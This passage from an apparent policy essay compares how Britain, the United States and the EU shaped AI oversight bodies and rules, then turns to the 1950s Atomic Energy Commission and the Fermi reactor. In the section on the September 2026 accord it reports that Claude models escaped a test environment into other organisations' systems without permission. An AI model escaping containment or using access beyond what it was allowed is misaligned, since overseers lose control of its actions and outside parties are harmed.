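Closeness to political power doesn't explain it either. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, though its website still places it in the science department. In September 2026 Jade Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Critics of CAISSI fear that its informal reporting line to the White House will muffle its findings, but the British institute still publishes despite its formal place at the centre of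 government. An open arrangement that Parliament can question may be less harmful than an informal one.

A more promising explanation is that the leading models come mostly from American companies (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it). A harsh British report on an American model does Britain little harm and can win it attention abroad, as the Mythos test did, whereas a harsh American report hurts a company that the administration wants to win. But this does not easily explain why the American office also stopped reporting on particular Chinese models, since those reports would have hurt nobody in the United States.

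The British institute has also had defenders near the top of government from the beginning. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It outlasted Sunak's government, and by May 2026 Leung was both its chief technology officer and an adviser on AI to Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister. It also survived Burnham's succession of Starmer in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) describe Burnham as facing a tension between domestic priorities and a harsher geopolitical environment. The American institute was created under Biden, and nobody close to Trump had much reason to defend it.

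Britain may need its institute more, too. A country without a leading developer of its own has few other ways to learn what the most capable models can do, and even fewer to influence the companies that make them. The two countries' instructions differ accordingly, since Kyle removed bias from the UK AISI's remit but did not ask it to resist foreign regulation or secure national "dominance" of standards. These explanations overlap, and comparing two countries is not enough to separate them.

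### Whether the word "security" protects an institute

Supporters of the new label can make a practical case for it. Politicians who dislike regulation still want protection from hackers and terrorists. An institute that works on those threats gains allies in the defence, police and intelligence services, which makes its budget harder for a finance minister to cut. Companies may also cooperate more readily with testers who look for dangerous abilities than with officials who might judge a chatbot's opinions.

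The British budget is consistent with this. The Treasury listed the extra £120 million under "AI Security", next to money for biosecurity and cyber defence. But the budget came twenty months after the renaming, and by then the Mythos test and a summer of misbehaving agents had given ministers new reasons to fund the institute. It might have received the same money if it were still called the AI Safety Institute.

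The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, and an official said this was policy "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

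The administration changed its mind after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

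The institute's security label did not preserve its access to models, and the White House gave security as its reason for stopping that access. This is a weakness in the strategy, because the more convincingly the institute shows that a model can break into computer networks, the more the model looks like a national asset that its home government should inspect first. A foreign government would have less reason to interfere if the institute were measuring the safety of a consumer product.

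Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They point out that other national institutes, including the American one, already use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect. They also want the institute to help British testing firms grow, in a market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would require a wider mandate and bring the institute closer to having a dual mandate, because it would set requirements for an industry it was also supposed to promote.

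### What the new focus left out

Objections came quickly. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope, and argued that somebody still had to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. On this view, the government was breaking a promise to deal with a range of harms through the institute.

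The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that the partnership with the defence laboratory suggested Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, even though such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that could threaten national security. A testing body that works closely with the military may be badly placed to criticise the military's use of AI.

The British record supports the objection about bias, but not the broader fear that "security" would come to mean only espionage and crime. The word now covers nearly everything that AI safety researchers worry about. The institute still studies loss of human control, funds alignment research, and has published a large study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. In October 2026 the government also said it would consider the risk of AI escaping oversight when it strengthens its cyber security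 law.

It has not expanded to cover discrimination. Ministers reply that other parts of government handle social harms. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and the Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI affects jobs. Yet Narayan opened the same speech with Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little until 1833, when the state hired inspectors who could enforce them. By that reasoning, people unfairly rejected by a hiring algorithm need more than a law and a grant programme, but the hundred experts with the best access to AI models work on other problems.

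### The network, the summits and other national institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that now have institutes like Britain's. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then neither of the two founding institutes had "safety" in its name. "Security" would have suited Britain, but all the members do measurement, and the word doesn't commit them to a view of what is dangerous.

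The international AI summits dropped "safety" from their titles before any government renamed its safety institute. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, while Biden was still president. France followed with the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The South Korean hosts put innovation and inclusion on the agenda beside safety, and India wanted to talk about development. Both wanted to discuss the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, which is a different motive from wanting to beat a rival.

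Several governments founded bodies with "safety" in the title and then looked for growth in their wider AI policy:

| Country | Body and founding date | Form | Main aim of wider AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Office within a public agency for information technology | Growth: a 2025 law promotes AI research and use |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Federal research programme with C$50 million over five years | Growth: in 2025 the AI minister promised less emphasis on warnings and regulation |
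| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute | National standing: a place among the top three AI powers |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | Network of universities and other partners | Growth: official guidelines of 2025 prefer "innovation over restraint" |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state institutes | Both safety and development, as its name indicates |

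Among these countries, South Korea comes closest to giving national rivalry as a reason, but its ambition is to be in the top three, which doesn't require beating every other country. The French name of Canada's institute uses *sécurité*, which covers both "safety" and "security", so the English choice between the two words can mean little elsewhere.

China's association has no direct equivalent in Britain or the United States. It brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its early role was largely to represent Chinese experts abroad. Regulators with legal powers control AI within China, so the association is a poor guide to how strict those controls are.

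### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union delayed part of its AI Act, a law that places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The makers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and put their systems through a conformity assessment. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems in its "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws. The new date for most of these systems is 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

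The Commission's immediate reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and that some member states had not appointed the authorities to check it. Officials also cited competitiveness, presenting the package as a way to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which compared Europe's economy with those of the United States and China.

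Late standards can't fully explain the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out that week, although the standards were already behind schedule. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay. By then the deadline was closer, but pressure from business and from Washington had also grown.

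European officials also spoke of a race. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that Europe could still lead. The omnibus focused mainly on costs and growth, so rivalry was more the background to the delay than the stated reason for it.

The delay also left in place the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 and include safety testing for the most powerful models. Europe mainly postponed protection against unfair or faulty decisions about jobs, credit and schooling. Britain had removed much the same kind of harm from its institute's remit nine months before the Commission proposed the delay.

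## How the race argument stopped or weakened new rules on AI

European officials talked mostly about costs and late standards when they postponed parts of the AI Act, whereas President Trump talked about China when he delayed an order on testing AI models before release. He called off the signing on 21 May 2026, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead. Twelve days later he signed a version that gave the government a third as much time to examine a model. A draft of the earlier version leaked and the final text is public, so the two can be compared.

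### The order Trump postponed

The order grew out of alarm over the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an urgent meeting at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Wall Street's chief executives about Mythos.

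Most of the draft order concerned the government's own defences against hackers. The part that affected developers was a voluntary scheme in which a company could ask whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" and, if it was, let the government examine it before release. Officials would have had up to 90 days with the model, according to The Washington Times (2026). They and a few chosen partners could then find and fix software weaknesses that the model might exploit.

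On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

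On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, without a ceremony. The table compares the signed order with published accounts of the draft.

| Provision | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
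| Test for a "covered" model | Secret benchmark of cyber abilities, led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Same |
| Government's own networks | New security directives, more hiring, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws | Same |

The access period is the only important difference. The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", who would normally receive it before the public does, so access would normally start a little more than 30 days before public release. But the scheme covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

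The order gives several agencies deadlines of 30 or 60 days, but it doesn't require developers to do anything. The White House stressed this when it announced the order: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It added that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

### Whether the race was the real reason

Scheduling might explain why the White House postponed the signing, but it doesn't explain why Trump said he disliked the text or why the access period shrank. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend, yet Trump eventually signed the order without an audience.

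Lobbying explains more of Trump's decision to halt the order. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks reportedly spoke to him beforehand. Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, telephoned that morning and, according to an official, "derailed it". He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Musk's part is harder to interpret, because just over two weeks earlier his company xAI had agreed to testing before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports.

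Sacks seems to have used the race argument in his lobbying, and Trump repeated it to reporters the same day, so lobbying and the race argument are compatible explanations here. A general dislike of regulation is a stronger rival explanation. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

The changes to the text help to choose between these explanations. If Trump had mainly feared licensing, he would probably have wanted stronger guarantees against it, but the signed order repeats the draft's guarantee word for word. If he had opposed all regulation, he could have dropped the scheme. Instead, the White House shortened the wait, which suggests a worry about speed. That worry need not have been about China, since a company that joins a voluntary scheme can also lose ground to an American competitor that stays out.

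The race argument therefore probably contributed to a twelve-day delay and a shorter access period. It did not stop the order, which had powerful supporters. Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed version.

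There were reasonable objections to the draft and to the final order, but only the objection about delay has much to do with a race. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but conceded that a 90-day delay is a real drawback in a fast-moving field. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so government testers might have faced a queue. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute accepted the final order as a step in the right direction, but worried that the NSA's director could use the secret threshold against companies in dispute with the government. Anthropic was in such a dispute, over a Pentagon contract.

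### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline of 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House gave no date for companies to start using the framework.

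In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework, arguing that secrecy helped the largest companies. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the previews, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

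The government has a good security reason to hide the benchmarks. A public test of hacking ability would show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, because China would gain little from knowing how a company hands over a model or how long officials keep it. If the procedure is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it is cooperating has done what the government asked.

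### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
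2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The first layer addresses incidents that had already happened. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

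The accord creates no legal duty to follow its four points, though a company that followed all of them would be safer than one that followed none. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". He also said of the companies that "they're really gonna be policing each other". Companies that compete for the same customers have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share a motive to keep quiet about practices they all follow.

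The race came up at the signing, but mostly in connection with data centres. Asked whether China might overtake the United States, Trump said it would not happen "unless we're stupid and we force these people into other countries". Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) also quotes Dario Amodei, who wanted everyone to work together so that "we can win safely", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who saw no conflict between innovation and safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the government's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

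The timing suggests that the companies may also have signed the voluntary accord to avoid a binding law. Two weeks earlier, news had emerged of a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). No evidence has emerged that the companies signed for this reason, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Meanwhile, Congress had stalled. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) describes House Democrats asking the Speaker to delay the September recess until members had passed some safeguards.

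### Two earlier cases with weaker evidence

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Trump's new testing order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The new order is weaker than Biden's because companies don't have to comply with it.

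The race argument played little part in the revocation of Biden's order. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to revoke it, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That promise did not mention China. The race argument appeared in the replacement order, signed by Trump three days after the revocation, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy.

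Similarly, some opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that it would help China. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they caused a disaster. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

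Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who worries about losing such companies may be thinking of Texas more than of Beijing. The campaign used the race argument and won, but the record gives no sign that the argument persuaded the person who made the decision. (Musk, who reportedly spoke to Trump before the postponement in 2026, had publicly supported SB 1047.)

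### The fight over state laws

After SB 1047, supporters of the race argument tried to block AI laws in every state at once with a proposed ten-year ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from Trump's budget bill. Even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. Opponents had argued that the ban would threaten children's safety online, as K-12 Dive reports. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their states' powers. Nearly all the senators chose specific laws that protected people at home over avoiding a possible loss to China.

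*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes Republican leaders' renewed attempt that November to put a ban in the annual defence bill. The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump acted alone by issuing Executive Order 14365. Its opening, one of the purest official versions of the Regulation Sacrifice, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and states that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

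The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Within days, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out that a president can't repeal a state law. Trump also asked for a federal law to override state AI laws, except those on child safety. The exemption suggests that the White House had learned from its defeat in the Senate.

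Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado, however, replaced its broad 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which relies mainly on giving people notice, in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", in a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

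Colorado's AI law comes closest to being a state rule that the federal campaign weakened. But Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order. The lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

### The rules that passed

California and New York adopted laws on frontier models when the race argument was most prominent. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, just over a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The table compares the two laws' requirements with those of the federal measures.

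| Measure | What developers must do | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 to January 2025 | Report large training runs and safety test results to the government | Possible under the Defense Production Act |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework, 2026 | Nothing; they may offer models for testing | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Nothing in law; six companies promised controls and audits | None |
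| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 became law partly because it required less than SB 1047, which would have mandated outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 mostly makes large developers disclose what they do and protects employees who report dangers. The race argument is weak against such a law, since a company can hardly lose its lead over China by writing down a safety plan it already has. SB 53's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which addressed the complaint that rules crush start-ups.

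The politics had also changed. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their report of June 2025 favoured transparency and incident reporting, so he could sign a bill based on recommendations he had requested. Anthropic, a leading American developer, endorsed SB 53, which made it hard to argue that the law would ruin American AI. Governors are also accountable to voters in their states, not for the national lead in AI. If those voters resemble Americans in general, most would choose safety rules over speed.

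The opposition may also have weakened the bills that passed. Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The argument about competition can weaken a law without stopping it if sponsors drop their strongest provisions because they expect industry to resist. But a governor may also prefer a modest rule on its merits, and sparing companies a second set of requirements was a good reason for New York to copy California.

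### The case for one light national standard

Supporters of a single federal rule have an argument that doesn't depend on China. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Complying with dozens of different laws could ruin a small company, even though it is only a nuisance for Google. The most serious dangers, such as a novice making a biological weapon, also cross state lines, and the federal government has the classified knowledge to test for them, while few state agencies could run the NSA's benchmark.

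The race is then a reason to keep the national rule light, because duplicate paperwork takes time from American engineers but not from Chinese developers. A light rule that Congress can pass may also protect people better than a strict one that it can't, particularly in the many states with no law on frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act is the best attempt to put this case into law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan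 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The bill Obernolte introduced in July requires risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him promising protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership. Unlike the ten-year ban, which offered the states nothing in return for their powers, this bill would replace some of their rules with federal ones. Its audit requirements would go further than SB 53.

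Uniformity is a reason to have one standard, but a strict standard would be just as uniform as a light one. Only the race argument favours a light standard, and that argument depends on how much the rules slow developers down. State laws on frontier models also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, because New York deliberately matched much of its law to California's. By the end of 2025 the states had produced something close to a common standard, while Congress was still arguing about whether to have one.

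### Where federal preemption stands

As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, though the White House had asked it in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to do this, and no court has settled the matter.

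After the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto any bill they pass, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes this threat will push the Democrats towards a light-touch law.

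The dispute has narrowed to a few words in the FRONTIER Act. The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any rule that protects people more. That would save the stricter state laws but give up much of the uniformity that the bill's supporters wanted. Somebody would also have to decide which of two different rules protects people more.

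## How the race for nuclear power shaped its regulators

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which until then had mainly made nuclear weapons, both to help private companies build a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Unlike the US AI testing office, the AEC could refuse a licence, so it had a full dual mandate to promote the technology and regulate it.

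### A race to build power stations

In the early 1950s the United States could have met its energy needs for many years without nuclear power, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the present Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most of the urgency to develop it came from competition with other countries. In October 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of electricity would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that the United States "will not take second place in the contest". The race was for prestige and influence as well as security, and Washington also worried about the progress of Britain, an ally.

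The arms race had earlier held civilian reactors back. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC gave priority to weapons and to reactors for submarines. The submarine work gave a head start to reactors cooled by pressurized water, and the AEC chose that design for the civilian plant it began planning in 1953 for Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

### Two jobs in one agency

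The 1954 act allowed private companies to own reactors for the first time. It repeatedly mentioned "the health and safety of the public", but legislators hardly discussed what the phrase required and left the standards to the AEC. All power reactors were then still under development, and the act required the AEC to regulate such reactors as little as public safety allowed.

Some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had considered creating one agency to develop nuclear power and another to regulate it. But few people understood reactors, and the two agencies would have had to compete to hire them.

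The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were more afraid of regulating too much than too little. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Harold Price, the AEC's chief regulator, ran a division that also promoted civilian uses of the atom. His staff drafted detailed rules for tracking uranium and plutonium in private hands, but dropped them when commissioners found them too burdensome. Price then argued that the material was so valuable that companies would guard it anyway, even if they kept their records "on the back of an envelope".

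The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, objected to the rule on the grounds that an enemy could secretly collect enough material for a weapon. He let it pass after the general manager warned about interfering with private business. Here, fear of the Soviet Union was a reason for stricter rules, but dislike of regulation outweighed that fear.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on a committee of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for advice on reactor safety. The physicist Edward Teller, who had chaired its predecessor, recalled that friends called his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The earlier group asked designers for the worst accident they could imagine, then tried to think of a worse one.

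### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

The reactor was to be a fast breeder. Most power reactors use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves them fast, and some turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, so the reactor can make at least as much fuel as it consumes. Liquid sodium carries the heat from the reactor, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

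Experience with breeder reactors was short and not reassuring. On 29 November 1955, the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho partly melted within about two seconds during a test. Earlier tests of the reactor had shown that under some conditions its reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas the reaction in a safe reactor slows down.

The advisory committee sent its conclusions to the AEC on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts showing that the Fermi reactor would be unsafe, but found "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It asked for a larger research programme and wanted results from a second, bigger reactor in Idaho, which was not due to operate until 1959. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the review, was fairly optimistic about the known problems. He worried more about building a full-sized plant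 without a prototype, because new technologies bring "serious surprises", many of them in "matters of apparently trivial detail".

The AEC's staff agreed that there were gaps in the evidence but expected research to fill them during construction. On that basis the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, for a conditional permit, which the AEC issued on 4 August. The company could build the reactor but could not run it until the company had shown that the reactor was safe. Five weeks before the vote, Strauss had told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August.

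The AEC also tried to keep the advisers' letter from the public. Murray had read its conclusions to the same subcommittee to argue for more research money. When the Joint Committee asked for the whole letter, the AEC sent it with a request for confidentiality, and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for the letter but did not receive it. The AEC argued that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their advice, which is a reasonable concern, but Price had already given the company a copy in June. In October the AEC released the letter and told the Joint Committee that its request for confidentiality had been "a mistake".

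### How much of the haste came from abroad

The politicians who talked most about a race in 1956 were not the ones pushing the Fermi reactor forward. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who described "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat", sponsored a bill with Holifield to make the AEC build several prototype reactors itself. Holifield used the race to argue both for more reactors and for more care about where to put them. He wanted the prototypes on isolated government land, and warned against taking "blind risks with human lives" near cities.

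Strauss and President Eisenhower thought private companies would do the job better. The House killed the Gore-Holifield bill less than two weeks before the AEC issued the Fermi permit, and the Fermi project was one of Strauss's best examples of private enterprise at work. A union official who opposed the permit accused Strauss of relaxing safety to prove "his ideological point". The official was guessing at Strauss's motives, but the domestic dispute over public and private power explains the permit's timing better than anything the Soviet Union was doing.

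Foreign competition still added pressure. At the hearing where Strauss mentioned the ceremony, Clarence Cannon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, had been complaining that the AEC had no programme "to maintain a lead, if you had a lead". He gave the slow progress at Fermi as an example. Strauss offered the ground-breaking date as proof that the company was serious, publicly committing himself before his agency had decided.

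| Step | Reason on record | Part played by foreign competition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening nuclear power to companies, 1954 | Prestige, future energy needs, faith in private enterprise | Large |
| Strauss's announcement of the ceremony, June 1956 | Complaints that the programme was slow and the lead in doubt | Direct |
| Fermi permit, August 1956 | Problems looked solvable; waiting might delay "a very important program" | Indirect |
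| Withholding the advisers' letter | Frank advice, independence from Congress | None stated |

Rivalry with the Soviets influenced what the AEC told the public about fallout from bomb tests more directly than it influenced the licensing of Fermi. The agency consistently put the mildest interpretation on the evidence about fallout, which Mazuzan and Walker attribute partly to its conviction that fallout was much less dangerous than falling behind the Soviets. At Fermi, rivalry created the programme and some of the impatience, but the decision to build before the tests were finished followed the AEC's usual licensing procedure. The AEC had already issued two permits this way, for better-understood designs, and nobody had objected.

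### What Congress changed in 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, was furious about the permit and had his staff study the AEC's licensing. He considered mandatory public hearings, publication of safety reports and a separate regulatory agency. The AEC opposed all three. Price and the AEC's general counsel argued that good engineers would not want to work for an agency that only regulated, and that such an agency would lose daily contact with the government laboratories where most of the knowledge was.

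Congress kept the AEC intact but required more public scrutiny of its reactor decisions. A law of September 1957 established the advisory committee by statute, so the AEC could no longer abolish or bypass it. The committee had to review every power reactor, and its reports had to be public. The law also required a public hearing on each application.

In the same statute, the Price-Anderson Act (named after Anderson and Congressman Melvin Price), Congress also strengthened the promotional half of the dual mandate by giving the industry substantial financial protection. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a bad accident, so the government promised up to $500 million per accident, and the law capped what companies could owe beyond their insurance.

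Britain was in the same race, but in 1959, after a fire at its Windscale plutonium reactor, it set up a separate inspectorate for commercial nuclear plants. The inspectorate had no authority over the government's own reactors, but it shows that a country could compete in nuclear power without having the same agency promote and license the industry.

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the Fermi permit in court. They won 2–1 on appeal in 1960 but lost 7–2 in the Supreme Court on 12 June 1961. The majority held that the AEC could leave its definitive finding on safety until the company applied to operate the plant, since problems that "seem insuperable now may be solved tomorrow". The court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" once a company has spent millions.

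The core partly melted on 5 October 1966. A piece of zirconium plate had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium, causing two fuel assemblies to overheat. Designers had added the plate late, as a precaution in case the core melted. Nobody was hurt, and the radioactive material stayed almost entirely inside the plant. The plant ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

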